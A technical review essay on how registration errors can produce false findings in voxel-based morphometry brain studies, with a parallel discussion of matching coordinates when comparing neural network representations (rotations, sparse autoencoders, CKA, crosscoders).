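# Registration artefacts in voxel-based morphometry and in comparisons of neural network representations

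## How brain scans and neural networks are compared point by point

Voxel-based morphometry (VBM) is a method for finding where in the brain groups of people differ in the amount of tissue. A magnetic resonance scan divides the head into voxels, small cubes commonly a millimetre on each side. VBM warps every scan in a study to fit a common reference brain, so that a given voxel falls on roughly the same piece of anatomy in everyone, and then compares the tissue voxel by voxel. John Ashburner and Karl Friston set out the procedure in *Voxel-based morphometry* (2000). Researchers have since used it to study ageing, Alzheimer's disease, juggling and political orientation.

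The comparison can go wrong even when the statistics are correct. If the warp puts different anatomy at the same voxel in two groups, or the software misclassifies a blood vessel as brain tissue, the map shows a difference, though the brains may have the same amount of tissue.

Researchers who compare artificial neural networks have a similar task. They feed the same inputs to two networks, record the internal activity of each, and look for what the networks share and what only one of them has. To do this, they must decide which part of one network corresponds to which part of the other. A bad match can create or hide a difference, and an overly loose match can create a similarity. The known false findings of VBM may therefore have counterparts among networks, and the same remedies may work there. But this parallel is an inference from two literatures that developed separately, and it needs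 testing case by case because it may hold for one kind of error and fail for another.

### From a scan to a statistical map

Current VBM software begins by labelling each voxel as grey matter (which holds most of the nerve cell bodies), white matter or fluid, a step called segmentation. Brightness alone is not enough to label a voxel, as Kurth, Luders and Gaser explain in *Voxel-Based Morphometry* (2015). The scanner's magnetic field is uneven, so the same tissue looks brighter in some places than in others, and the program must correct for this first. A voxel on the border between grey matter and fluid also contains some of both. Many programs therefore estimate fractions, so a voxel that is half grey matter gets the value 0.5. Some also use maps of where each tissue usually lies, which help with typical brains but mislead with others, such as children's. The toolbox described in *CAT* (Gaser,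 Dahnke and colleagues, 2024) uses such maps for a starting estimate, then refines the labels with a method that does not need them.

Registration then warps the segmented brain to fit the template, the study's reference brain. The program first uses twelve numbers to shift, rotate, scale and shear the whole image. This corrects position and overall size but not local shape, so the program then applies a nonlinear warp, which can stretch one region while compressing its neighbour. Lambert, Ashburner and Phillips (2020), in *Voxel-Based Morphometry*, the slides of a course on the SPM software, describe choosing this warp as a compromise between minimising the mismatch between the images and minimising the distortion. The template is often made from the study's own brains. The program averages them, registers each one to the average, and repeats both steps, which gradually sharpens the average.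 The match is never perfect, because some people lack folds that others have.

If the program could warp every brain until it was identical to the template, every warped map would hold the same values. A test on those values would find nothing, because all the differences between people would be in the warps. FSL's *Structural Analysis*, a set of course slides for a software package from Oxford, describes the trade-off as one where too little nonlinear warping leaves "no correspondence" and too much leaves "no difference".

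Modulation restores the original tissue volumes by multiplying each warped value by the local ratio of original to warped volume. Lambert and colleagues illustrate this with a row of two voxels full of grey matter, each with the value 1. In the template, the same structure is four voxels long. After stretching, the unmodulated values are 1, 1, 1, 1, because each voxel is still pure grey matter, but the total has gone from 2 to 4. The warp stretches the middle more than the ends, so each end voxel of the template holds two thirds of an original voxel and each middle one holds a third. The modulated values are therefore 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, which still sum to 2.

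For the general rule, let $\varphi$ send each point $x$ of the template back to the point of the original brain that the warp placed there, and let $g$ be the grey matter fraction in the original brain. The modulated value is

$$m(x) = g(\varphi(x))\,\lvert \det D\varphi(x) \rvert .$$

The second factor is the Jacobian determinant, the volume of original brain mapped to each unit of template volume. The FSL course illustrates this with two-dimensional drawings, in which a patch that shrinks from 3 square millimetres to 1 has a factor of about 3, and one that grows from 1/3 of a square millimetre to 1 has a factor of about 1/3.

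Including or omitting modulation changes what the study measures. Good, Johnsrude and colleagues (2001) analysed their scans both ways in *A Voxel-Based Morphometric Study of Ageing in 465 Normal Adult Human Brains*. Modulated maps are used to test for differences in the absolute amount of grey matter, while unmodulated maps are used to test for differences in its concentration, the share of a region that grey matter fills. An unmodulated result depends on the differences that registration failed to remove. A modulated result also depends directly on the warp, which supplies one of the two factors in the formula, so an error in the warp becomes an error in the measured amount.

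The program then smooths the map, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of that value and those around it. Lambert and colleagues usually recommend a blur between 6 and 12 millimetres wide. Smoothing makes the data better suited to standard tests, makes the analysis most sensitive to effects about as large as the blur, and hides small registration errors. But a voxel then no longer represents a single place, because its value depends on how much grey matter lies anywhere nearby, including on the far side of a fold.

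In the last step, the program runs the same statistical test at every voxel. It fits a linear model, $y = X\beta + e$, where $y$ holds one value per person at that voxel, $X$ records each person's group (and usually age, sex and head size), $\beta$ holds the effects and $e$ is the leftover variation. With so many voxels, some will pass an ordinary threshold by chance, so researchers set a stricter one, commonly such that only one whole map in twenty would show any false finding.

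That threshold protects only against chance. If the software makes the same mistake in most members of one group, the test cannot distinguish it from a real effect, and a larger sample makes it more significant. Good and colleagues found that their standard procedure often labelled veins, fat under the scalp and marrow spaces in the skull as grey matter. In a separate comparison of men and women, it produced large significant clusters along the veins and outside the brain. The procedure was very repeatable despite these errors. When they scanned ten people twice on one day, the measured volume of grey matter varied by less than half a percent, both with the standard procedure and with a version that had added steps to remove non-brain tissue.

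### What a significant voxel can mean

Lambert and colleagues teach their students to weigh six explanations when a VBM map shows more or less grey matter in one group.

- Thickening: the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet of grey matter, is thicker there.
- Thinning: the cortex is thinner there.
- Misclassification: the program labels some other tissue as grey matter, or misses grey matter that is present.
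- Misregistration: the warp brings different anatomy to the same voxel in different people.
- Contrast: grey and white matter differ more, or less, in brightness in one group's scans, so the program draws the border between them in another place.
- Folding: the cortex folds differently, so a region of the same size contains more or less of it.

Only thickening and thinning are changes in cortical thickness. The FSL course uses the same illustrations, which it credits to Ashburner, under the heading of a "controversial approach". It also points students to Fred Bookstein's 2001 objection to using VBM on imperfectly registered images.

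The remaining four include different sorts of error. Misregistration is a failure of the software. Folding is real anatomy, so if two groups' cortices fold differently, that difference is real, but it isn't a difference in thickness. A change in contrast can come from the scanner or from the tissue. Whether a finding counts as an artefact therefore depends partly on what the researchers say it shows.

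### Networks without common coordinates

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for every input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the representation at a layer as a matrix $R$ of size $N \times D$, with one row for each of $N$ inputs and one column for each of $D$ units. A thousand sentences and a layer of 512 units give a matrix with 1,000 rows and 512 columns. When two networks process the same sentences, the rows of their matrices correspond automatically, because row 12 holds the activations for the same sentence in both.

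The columns are hard to match between networks. A column corresponds roughly to a voxel in VBM, but voxels are loosely comparable even before registration, since everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head. Column 12 in one network has no such correspondence to column 12 in another network that started training from different random values. Units also don't have neighbours in the way that voxels do, so there is no obvious sense in which a match could be slightly off.

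Reordering the units shows why. Let a layer compute $\sigma(W_1x)$, where $x$ is the input, $W_1$ holds the layer's weights and $\sigma$ is a simple function that acts on each unit separately. The next layer multiplies the result by $W_2$. Now shuffle the units with a permutation matrix $P$ and shuffle the weights of the next layer to match:

$$W_2P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

Reordering a layer's units together with their connections does not change the network's output for any input. A layer of 512 units has 512! such orderings, and nothing in training favours one over another.

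Some parts of a network allow more than reordering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) arranges these function-preserving changes in a hierarchy for transformers, the design behind current language models. The layers of a transformer all read from and add to one running vector, the residual stream. Many models rescale this vector by its overall size before each reading, an operation with the name RMSNorm. A rotation does not alter the size, so one can rotate the entire residual stream, adjust the weights that read and write it (after merging RMSNorm's own weights into them), and obtain exactly the same outputs. The attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, are freer still. They compare words through the product of a "query" map $W_Q$ and a "key" map $W_K$, and any invertible matrix $M$ cancels out of that product:

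$$(XW_QM)(XW_KM^{-\top})^{\top} = XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}.$$

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds that the order of the attention heads, the parallel parts of such a layer, is also arbitrary, and that some schemes for encoding word positions narrow the choice of $M$. A rotation in the middle of the earlier example would not cancel, because it would mix the units before $\sigma$ acts on them. The right way to match two networks therefore depends on which part of the networks is being compared.

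Researchers can check whether two networks share coordinates with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,W_{d,i} + b_d .$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The encoder weights $W_e$ detect which dictionary entries are present, the rows $W_{d,i}$ are the entries' directions, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. The number of entries $M$ is much larger than the number of units. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Each entry is called a latent and is meant to represent one concept. A dictionary from one network can work on another only if both use similar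 coordinates.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model with 512 numbers in its residual stream. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. From the third layer on, the dictionary of one copy scored below zero on the others. McCann then fitted a single rotation for each pair of copies at each position in the network, and the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were about as large as random ones, with an average distance from no rotation of 31.99, compared with the $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$ expected for a random rotation.

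This is good evidence that the raw coordinates do not match, but weaker evidence that the copies are the same once rotated. After rotation, the activity of a given latent in two copies correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, up from nearly zero. In a smaller model that McCann also examined, the dictionary scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so a high score is little evidence about individual concepts. Oddly, when each copy had its own dictionary, at least 99 percent of the entries at intermediate layers had a close counterpart in the other copy's dictionary without any rotation. Random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave hardly any such pairs. One possible explanation is that the dictionaries began their own training from the same random values and moved only a little.

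Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a finished base model further, for instance to make it a chat assistant, so the new model starts out in the base model's coordinates. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) relies on earlier findings that the inputs to each layer stay consistent during fine-tuning, but it aligns separately pre-trained models before transferring anything between them. The post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that the base model's dictionary worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but failed for Gemma v1 2B. It also failed on activations of extreme size, which made up less than 1 percent of the total, and those errors then spread.

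Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is most like scanning one person twice in VBM. Lambert and colleagues note that registration within a person is much more accurate than registration between people. Many comparisons of base and fine-tuned models skip the matching step entirely. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and word position, and uses the difference to infer what the fine-tuning was about. This subtraction only makes sense if each column of activations has the same meaning in both models.

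*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the original model's dictionary to read four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B. It argues that any change in the latents must reflect a real shift in the representation, since the dictionary stays fixed. A fixed dictionary does rule out artefacts from changes in the dictionary, but a slight drift of the coordinates would also change the latents. Such drift does happen over long training. McCann compared an early and a final snapshot of one Pythia-70m run, and a dictionary from one scored −0.86 on the other, or 0.73 after a rotation. Those snapshots span nearly all of the model's original training, and most fine-tuning is far shorter, so the result does not overturn the paper's assumption, but it is a reason to check it for each pair of models.

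### Five ways to match two representations

The simplest approach compares the representations unit by unit. For each column of $R$, the researcher finds the most strongly correlated column of the other representation $R'$, and then averages these correlations. Reordering the units does not affect the score, but two networks that compute the same function in rotated coordinates can get a low score.

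Procrustes alignment looks for the best rotation (reflections count too) before it compares anything:

$$d(R,R') = \min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A standard matrix decomposition gives the best $Q$ directly. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, extend this to many networks at once, in a way that closely resembles the building of a VBM template. They average all the representations, rotate each one towards the average, average again, and repeat. They tested the result on 21 image-recognition networks and 5,000 images that had played no part in the fitting. Given one network's representation of an image, the nearest representation in another network belonged to the same image 64 to 87 percent of the time, where guessing would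 succeed once in 5,000 tries. Yet the correlation between networks along single dimensions of the shared space was only about 0.35 to 0.53. Rotation brought the networks close enough to recognise an image, and left a good deal of difference in the individual coordinates.

A trained map drops the restriction to rotations. With centred columns, linear regression gives the score

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert R' - RW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R'\rVert_F^2},$$

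the share of one representation that a linear function of the other can predict. Stitching goes a step further: it joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map, and measures how well the combination performs. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* trains maps of this kind between the residual streams of different language models. Here the trade-off from the FSL slides returns in another form. If a layer has more units than there are inputs, an unrestricted linear map can generally turn any representation into any other, and a perfect fit then means nothing. Klabunde and colleagues report a version of this objection from Kornblith and colleagues, who preferred measures that ignore rotations but not every invertible map.

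One can also avoid matching columns altogether and compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. The table $S = RR^{\top}$ holds the similarity of every input to every other, and rotation has no effect on it, because $(RQ)(RQ)^{\top} = RR^{\top}$. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two such tables. In its common linear form, again with centred columns,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(SS')}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(SS)\,\operatorname{tr}(S'S')}} ,$$

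where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the two networks may have different numbers of units. Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at close relations. It lists the $k$ inputs most similar to input $i$ in each network, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}'(i)$, and averages the ratio

$$\frac{\lvert \mathcal{N}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}'(i)\rvert}{\lvert \mathcal{N}(i)\cup\mathcal{N}'(i)\rvert}$$

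over all inputs. CKA gives one number for a whole set of inputs, so it cannot show where two networks disagree. Both scores also need a chance level for comparison, since unrelated representations need not score zero.

The last approach describes both networks with one dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first translates the activations of several language model families into a common space, and then trains a single sparse autoencoder on 400,000 activations from four of them. It preserved 93.8 to 98.8 percent of the usefulness of dictionaries made for each model separately, as judged by how well the models still predicted text from the reconstructions. A crosscoder builds the sharing into the dictionary itself: each latent has one direction for each model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, sees the main advantage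 of crosscoders in comparing different architectures, though researchers also use them on base and fine-tuned models. For that case *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the usual measure of whom a latent belongs to,

$$\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert},$$

where $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$ are the directions of latent $i$ in the base and the fine-tuned model. Researchers read a value near 0.5 as a concept that both models have, and a value near 1 as one that only the base model has. What the ratio measures directly is the length of two vectors that the crosscoder learned.

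## The dispute over imperfectly registered brain images

In 2001, a year after Ashburner and Friston set out VBM, the statistician Fred Bookstein published "'Voxel-Based Morphometry' Should Not Be Used with Imperfectly Registered Images" in *NeuroImage*. No registration between two people's brains is perfect, so the article amounts to a case against the whole method. Ashburner and Friston replied in the same issue, disputing much of the article but accepting that a registration error can show up as a finding. Later researchers have tried to measure how large such errors are and which groups they affect.

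### How a shifted border imitates missing tissue

Bookstein argued that wherever registration is only partial, the difference at a voxel mixes anatomy with matching error, and the statistics cannot separate the two. *A Critical Analysis of Voxel Based Morphometry (VBM)* (Thacker, 2003), a tutorial for researchers and students at the University of Manchester, collects quotations from the dispute, drawing on a workshop paper Bookstein gave in Leeds. In one quotation, Bookstein calls the pattern of significant changes "a function of misregistration as much as true geometric variation". He also held that results near the edge of a tissue are too unstable to trust, and smoothing widens the affected zone.

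A made-up case shows how large the problem can be. Take a sharp border with a grey matter fraction of 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and smooth it with a blur 8 millimetres wide, a common choice. The width refers to the bell curve at half its height, so the standard deviation is $\sigma = 8/2.355 \approx 3.4$ mm. After smoothing, the values fall gradually from 1 to 0, and the slope at the border is

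$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.12 \text{ per mm}.$$

Now suppose that two groups have identical brains, but the warp leaves this border half a millimetre further in, on average, in one group. At a voxel on the border, the group averages then differ by $\delta \approx 0.06$. With $n$ people in each group and a standard deviation $s$ within each, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2/n}} .$$

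If $s$ is 0.08, $t$ is about 2.8 with 30 people per group and about 5.2 with 100. A threshold that corrects for the whole brain is usually near 5, so the false difference would be significant only in the larger study. The false difference is half as big four millimetres from the border and nearly gone at eight millimetres.

A real retreat of the border by half a millimetre would give the same numbers. Modulation doesn't help either, because a plain shift changes no volumes. The Jacobian determinant is therefore 1, and the modulated values equal the unmodulated ones.

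*Subject Based Registration for Individualized Analysis of Diffusion Tensor MRI* reports a similar problem in real scans of a different kind, which measure how strongly water diffuses in one direction. Water does this much more in white matter than in grey matter or fluid. When the program registered people's scans to a standard atlas, it placed some grey matter and fluid voxels on the atlas's white matter. Up to half of those misplaced voxels contributed to clusters that looked like abnormal white matter.

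Thacker points out that if researchers distrust the results near edges and discard them, they lose the results from the only places where the images themselves determine the alignment. Inside a uniform patch of grey matter all voxels look alike, so the registration program can only find a match at the edges and must interpolate everywhere else.

### The reply from the method's inventors

In *Why voxel-based morphometry should be used*, Ashburner and Friston answer Bookstein on three points. One is that he misunderstood what VBM is for. In a passage that Thacker quotes, they describe a method designed to be sensitive to small-scale differences while discounting differences in position and other large-scale features. Good and colleagues likewise wrote that their warps did not attempt to match every fold. On this view, some mismatch is intended because it contains the local differences that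 the test is meant to detect.

Bookstein called the claim to have discounted global shape "wholly metaphorical", which seems right given what the software does. The warp removes only the differences that its limited flexibility allows, so what remains may include differences in position as well as local differences in tissue.

Ashburner and Friston agree with Bookstein that systematic registration errors can produce VBM findings. These errors are in the same direction throughout a group, whereas errors that differ from person to person mostly add noise.

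A warp that resists stretching can easily make errors of this kind. Suppose that a border lies $d$ millimetres from its place in the template, and the program moves it by the distance $u$ that minimises

$$(d-u)^2 + \lambda u^2 .$$

The first term is the remaining mismatch and the second is a penalty for distortion. Their sum is smallest when $u = d/(1+\lambda)$, which leaves $\lambda d/(1+\lambda)$ uncorrected. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the warp covers 80 percent of the distance. If the border lies an average of 2.5 millimetres further in in one group, half a millimetre of that difference remains after registration, the same shift as in the example above. This is a simplification, because real programs balance mismatch and distortion over the whole image at once, but it shows how a perfectly repeatable procedure can produce errors in the same direction for most of a group.

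The last part of the reply concerns Bookstein's argument about testing smooth data voxel by voxel. Ashburner and Friston say that the argument holds when there is no error variance but does not matter with actual data. If $s$ were zero in the formula for $t$, any shift would give an infinite $t$, even far from the border. Real brains vary, and this variation hides small shifts much better in small samples than in large ones. With $s$ at 0.08, a shift of a tenth of a millimetre reaches a $t$ of 5 with about 2,300 people per group, and the largest population studies now scan more people than that.

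Thacker criticises VBM far more harshly than anyone does in the published exchange. Thacker argues that an unexpected change may be misregistration, and that VBM may find nothing when there is a change. Even when VBM finds an expected change, the map doesn't show where the most tissue was lost, because significance depends on how variable a region is as well as on how much it has shrunk. The point about variability is fair, and readers of VBM maps easily forget it. But a null result is weak evidence with any statistical test, and researchers can check an unexpected change by outlining the structure by hand.

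Thacker also estimates that the peak of a significant region could be displaced by 5 millimetres if sensitivity doubles over two standard deviations of a 14-millimetre blur. Thacker seems to treat 14 millimetres as the standard deviation. If it is the width at half height, as is usual for smoothing in VBM, the displacement is about 2 millimetres.

### Why perfect registration would leave nothing to find

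Good and colleagues hoped that better registration, using more detailed warps, would eventually solve some of their problems. Thacker replied that the original, unmodulated form of VBM would then detect no changes at all, which is the "no difference" end of the trade-off in the FSL course. The objection is that the method's results depend on a flaw that its developers are trying to remove.

Modulation offers a way out. If registration is perfect, the warped grey matter equals the template's own, $\tau(x)$, in every person, but the modulated value is

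$$m(x) = \tau(x)\,\lvert\det D\varphi(x)\rvert ,$$

which still varies between people, because the warp had to shrink or stretch their brains by different amounts. In this limit, modulated VBM becomes much the same as tensor-based morphometry, a method that tests the warps directly. Ashburner and Friston discuss the relationship between the two methods in their reply.

*Voxel-based morphometry with templates and validation in a mouse model of Huntington's* therefore considers Bookstein's objection much less important for modulated maps of tissue fractions than for maps that label each voxel as grey matter or not. It adds that modulation does not remove the objection entirely. Patients may move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, or lie in a different position, and either can produce a systematic difference between images.

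Modulation also has a weakness. In the earlier illustration, a warp stretched two grey voxels unevenly to four, giving modulated values of 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. An even stretch would have given 1/2 in all four places. Both warps match the template perfectly and preserve the total. The images provide no basis for choosing between them, so the result depends on the program's penalty for distortion. Modulated VBM should therefore be more dependable for the total volume of a structure than for the value at any voxel inside it.

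*Assessing age-related gray matter decline with voxel-based morphometry depends significantly on segmentation* (Callaert, Ribbens and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study in which Kennedy and colleagues compared VBM with manual tracing in 200 people. VBM gave reliable results when averaged over meaningful anatomical regions. At single voxels it tended to overestimate age differences, particularly beside white matter or fluid, where Bookstein's argument implies errors should occur.

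*Geometric properties of caudate and putamen mark the progression of Huntington's disease* found weak signs that the scan signal fades inside these deep brain structures in early Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, separately from any loss of volume. For this reason, it suggests that researchers reconsider VBM without modulation. Returning to this older method would also bring back its dependence on imperfect registration.

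### Landmarks in healthy and diseased brains

Measuring the size of registration errors requires knowing where the same anatomical point lies in different brains. Pereira, Williams and colleagues, in *Assessment of SPM5's brain registration performance using landmark points*, marked 20 such points by hand on the scans of 40 people: ten healthy controls, ten with mild Alzheimer's disease, ten with frontotemporal dementia and ten with semantic dementia. The form of frontotemporal dementia that affects behaviour mainly shrinks the frontal lobes. Semantic dementia causes severe and very localised shrinkage at the front of the temporal lobes.

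The program SPM5 registered each scan, and the researchers then applied the same warp to the points. A perfect warp would put the tip of the left temporal lobe on the same spot in all ten members of a group. They measured the actual spread as a standard deviation in each direction. These are some of their figures for SPM5, in voxels, ordered left–right, front–back, up–down.

| Landmark | Controls | Alzheimer's disease |
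|---|---|---|
| Anterior commissure (a small bundle of fibres near the centre) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Right hippocampal head | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 1.5, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Frontal surface | 0.8, 0.9, 3.5 | 0.7, 0.8, 2.5 |
| Occipital surface (back of the brain) | 1.7, 0.7, 2.1 | 2.5, 0.9, 2.8 |

Registration significantly improved the match overall, but the match was far better in the centre of the brain than on parts of its surface. On the frontal surface, registration made the vertical spread worse. Before the warp, with the brains aligned only by hand, that spread was 1.3 voxels in controls and 1.1 in patients. In the right hippocampal head, a structure that Alzheimer's disease shrinks early, the left–right spread was nearly four times as large in patients as in controls. The left hippocampal head showed almost no difference (1.3 against 1.2), and each group had only ten people, so the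 right-side difference is weak evidence on its own.

The fuller study by Pereira, Xiong and colleagues (2010), *Registration accuracy for VBM studies varies according to region and degenerative disease*, supports the general pattern. It found that registration error varied by region with every method tested, and that the pattern of error across regions depended on the disease. Results were worst for semantic dementia, which causes extreme local shrinkage. The researchers were testing the common claim that VBM is more objective than measuring chosen regions by hand because it treats all of the brain alike. They found that VBM does not treat all regions alike, at least in the registration step.

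The conference figures measure scatter within a group, not the shift between group averages in the worked example. If a border lands too far left in some patients and too far right in others, its average position stays the same, and the main effect is a loss of sensitivity. With the slope computed above, a scatter of one millimetre at a border produces a standard deviation of about 0.12 by itself, more than the 0.08 in the example. A region with more scatter needs a larger loss of tissue to reach significance, so a blank area on the map may reflect poor registration there.

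Unequal scatter can also create a false difference, though a smaller one. Suppose a border has the same average position in both groups but scatters by 1 millimetre in the first and by 2 millimetres in the second. At a point 3.4 millimetres inside the grey matter, the smoothed values average 0.83 in the first group and 0.81 in the second. The group with more scatter, which in a dementia study would usually be the patients, appears to have slightly less grey matter.

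Pereira and colleagues also had a known answer to test against, because they had measured the hippocampus by hand in the people with Alzheimer's disease and confirmed that it had shrunk. DARTEL, a newer and more flexible registration method, gave the worst result when they used raw scans, and was "grossly insensitive" to this shrinkage. It did excellently once they had removed the skull from the images and corrected the uneven brightness.

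### Young and elderly brains in four pipelines

Healthy ageing is a useful test because it is undisputed that older people have less grey matter on average, but how much less is an open question. Callaert and colleagues scanned 21 young adults (mean age 23) and 18 elderly adults (mean age 66) and processed the scans in four ways.

The older SPM routine, in SPM5 and SPM8, builds its warp from a small set of smooth functions, so it can make only limited local adjustments. The DARTEL pipeline combines the more flexible DARTEL warp with SPM8's newer segmentation. FSL also allows very local warps. The fourth method, IBSNRR, fits a labelled atlas to each brain with a flexible, fluid-like warp and measures whole regions in each person's own scan, without comparing voxels between people.

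The methods also differ in the tissue maps that guide their segmentation. The table below lists these maps, total grey matter and the size of the age effect in three regions. The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

| Pipeline | People behind the tissue maps | Total grey matter, young and elderly (ml) | Frontal lobe, $d$ | Parietal lobe, $d$ | Occipital lobe, $d$ |
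|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older SPM | Young adults | 741 and 625 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 1.23 |
| DARTEL | Adults of all ages | 688 and 653 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| FSL | No maps used | 627 and 563 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 0.88 |
| IBSNRR | 20 adults, median age 31 | 758 and 682 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 0.50 |

For the same 39 people, the older SPM routine estimated a grey matter loss of 116 millilitres, and DARTEL's pipeline estimated 35. After a strict correction for multiple tests, DARTEL's pipeline found no significant age effect in any region of the cortex, while the older routine found one in nearly all of the larger regions. The results were stranger in some deep structures, such as the thalamus, where the older routine found less grey matter in the elderly ($d$ = 0.89), DARTEL's pipeline found practically no difference, and FSL found somewhat more in the elderly.

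Callaert and colleagues calculated the figures in the table in each person's own scan, before warping anyone to the common template. The differences therefore arise in segmentation, before registration, so they aren't evidence that stiff warping inflates the age effect, though Callaert and colleagues suggest that it may.

Registration still plays a part, because segmentation in SPM includes a registration step. The program warps its tissue maps onto the brain and uses them to estimate which tissue each voxel contains. Older people have wider fissures and fluid-filled ventricles. If the maps come from young adults and the warp is too stiff to widen the fissures, the maps will give the wrong tissue probabilities along the edges of the fissures. The voxel maps are consistent with this explanation. When the researchers applied the same warp to all four segmentations, the methods' results on ageing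 differed mainly on the surface of the brain, near large folds and fissures. Mislabelling can also have causes in the tissue itself, which a better warp would not fix.

This leaves two possible causes, the stiff warp and the young tissue maps, and the older SPM routine has both. IBSNRR combines fairly young maps with a flexible warp and gives much smaller effects than the older routine. This suggests that the stiff warp is the cause, but the evidence is weak because IBSNRR's atlas also contains far more detail about the folds.

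To examine registration directly, Callaert and colleagues combined each of the three VBM segmentations with each of the three warps, with modulation, and compared the nine maps by eye. The age differences seemed stronger with the older SPM warp than with DARTEL, with FSL in between. This agrees with the elastic sketch above, but they did not quantify the effect.

No one knows which result is correct. Callaert and colleagues say they cannot identify the best method without a true value to compare with, so the older routine may exaggerate the loss, or DARTEL's pipeline may understate it. They also chose groups from opposite ends of adult life, which probably makes the disagreement larger than it would be in most studies. Still, their data establish that the choice of software can change the apparent effect of ageing by about a factor of two in the frontal and parietal lobes, and by a factor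 of three in total volume.

### Templates made from the group

Many programs use a standard template made by averaging brain scans of 152 healthy young adults. An elderly or diseased brain needs a larger warp to fit this template than a young, healthy brain does, so any error that grows with the size of the warp will mostly affect the elderly or diseased group. *A fast diffeomorphic image registration algorithm* (Ashburner, 2007), which introduced DARTEL, recommends using an average of many brains as the template, because registering to an average generally takes smaller, less error-prone warps than registering to an unusually shaped brain.

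DARTEL builds its template by repeatedly averaging the study's own brain scans. Ashburner demonstrated this with 471 scans, including the 465 that Good and colleagues had used. The program warped the scans in 18 rounds and recomputed the average after every three. It penalised distortion heavily at first, then relaxed the penalty twice. The early averages were blurred, so the program first matched the brains' broad shape, then finer details as the average sharpened. The whole process took two weeks on an ordinary computer.

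The warp itself works differently from older ones. A simple program adds a displacement $u(x)$ to each point in one go, and large displacements can then make the image fold over itself, so that two points land on the same spot. DARTEL treats $u$ as a velocity and lets each point drift along with it for one unit of time:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = u(\Phi), \qquad \Phi_0(x) = x .$$

It computes this by taking one small step, $\Phi_{1/64}(x) = x + u(x)/64$, and then applying the result to itself six times, doubling the time covered each time. The final warp is smooth, never folds, and can be inverted by running the flow backwards. Such a warp is called a diffeomorphism. In Ashburner's test, warping points forwards and then backwards returned them to within 0.02 voxels of their start on average, compared with about 0.15 when the inverse came from the simple method.

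These gains concern the mathematics of the warp, and a warp can be smooth and invertible but still align the wrong folds. Ashburner tested anatomical usefulness indirectly, by predicting people's age and sex from their warps. DARTEL's best error for age was 6.50 years, compared with 6.68 for a simple warp, a difference that Ashburner says may not be significant. He also explains that checking how similar the images look after registration isn't enough, because overfitting can increase that similarity. He writes that hand-placed landmarks would be a better test. When Pereira and colleagues ran such a test in their conference study, DARTEL did not place the points significantly closer together than standard SPM5. They suggested that registration might be approaching a limit beyond which making images more similar no longer improves the anatomical match.

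A more representative template also has limited benefits. In the elastic sketch, moving the template adds the same amount to every person's $d$, so it doesn't change the shift between the groups, which depends on the stiffness of the warp and on how far apart the groups are. A better template helps where errors grow faster than the distance, for instance where a brain is so unlike the template that the program matches the wrong fold. *Evaluating normalized registration and preprocessing methodologies for the analysis of brain MRI* gives an example from children with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that enlarges the ventricles. It scored registration by the overlap of matching regions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With the best method, adding a children's atlas as an intermediate step raised the median from 0.650 to 0.659. Deep regions near the ventricles matched worse when the ventricles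 were larger.

Making a template from the study's own participants also causes problems. *Understanding variability in brain MRI templates* states that the number of people needed for a representative average is still unclear. Many clinical studies have only ten or twenty patients. Pereira, Acosta-Cabronero and colleagues (2013), in *VBM with viscous fluid registration of gray matter segments in SPM*, add that a single badly segmented brain can contaminate the average and introduce errors into everyone else's registration. In their groups with severe shrinkage, DARTEL's template stayed blurred despite repeated averaging, and the significant regions were broad and had little anatomical detail.

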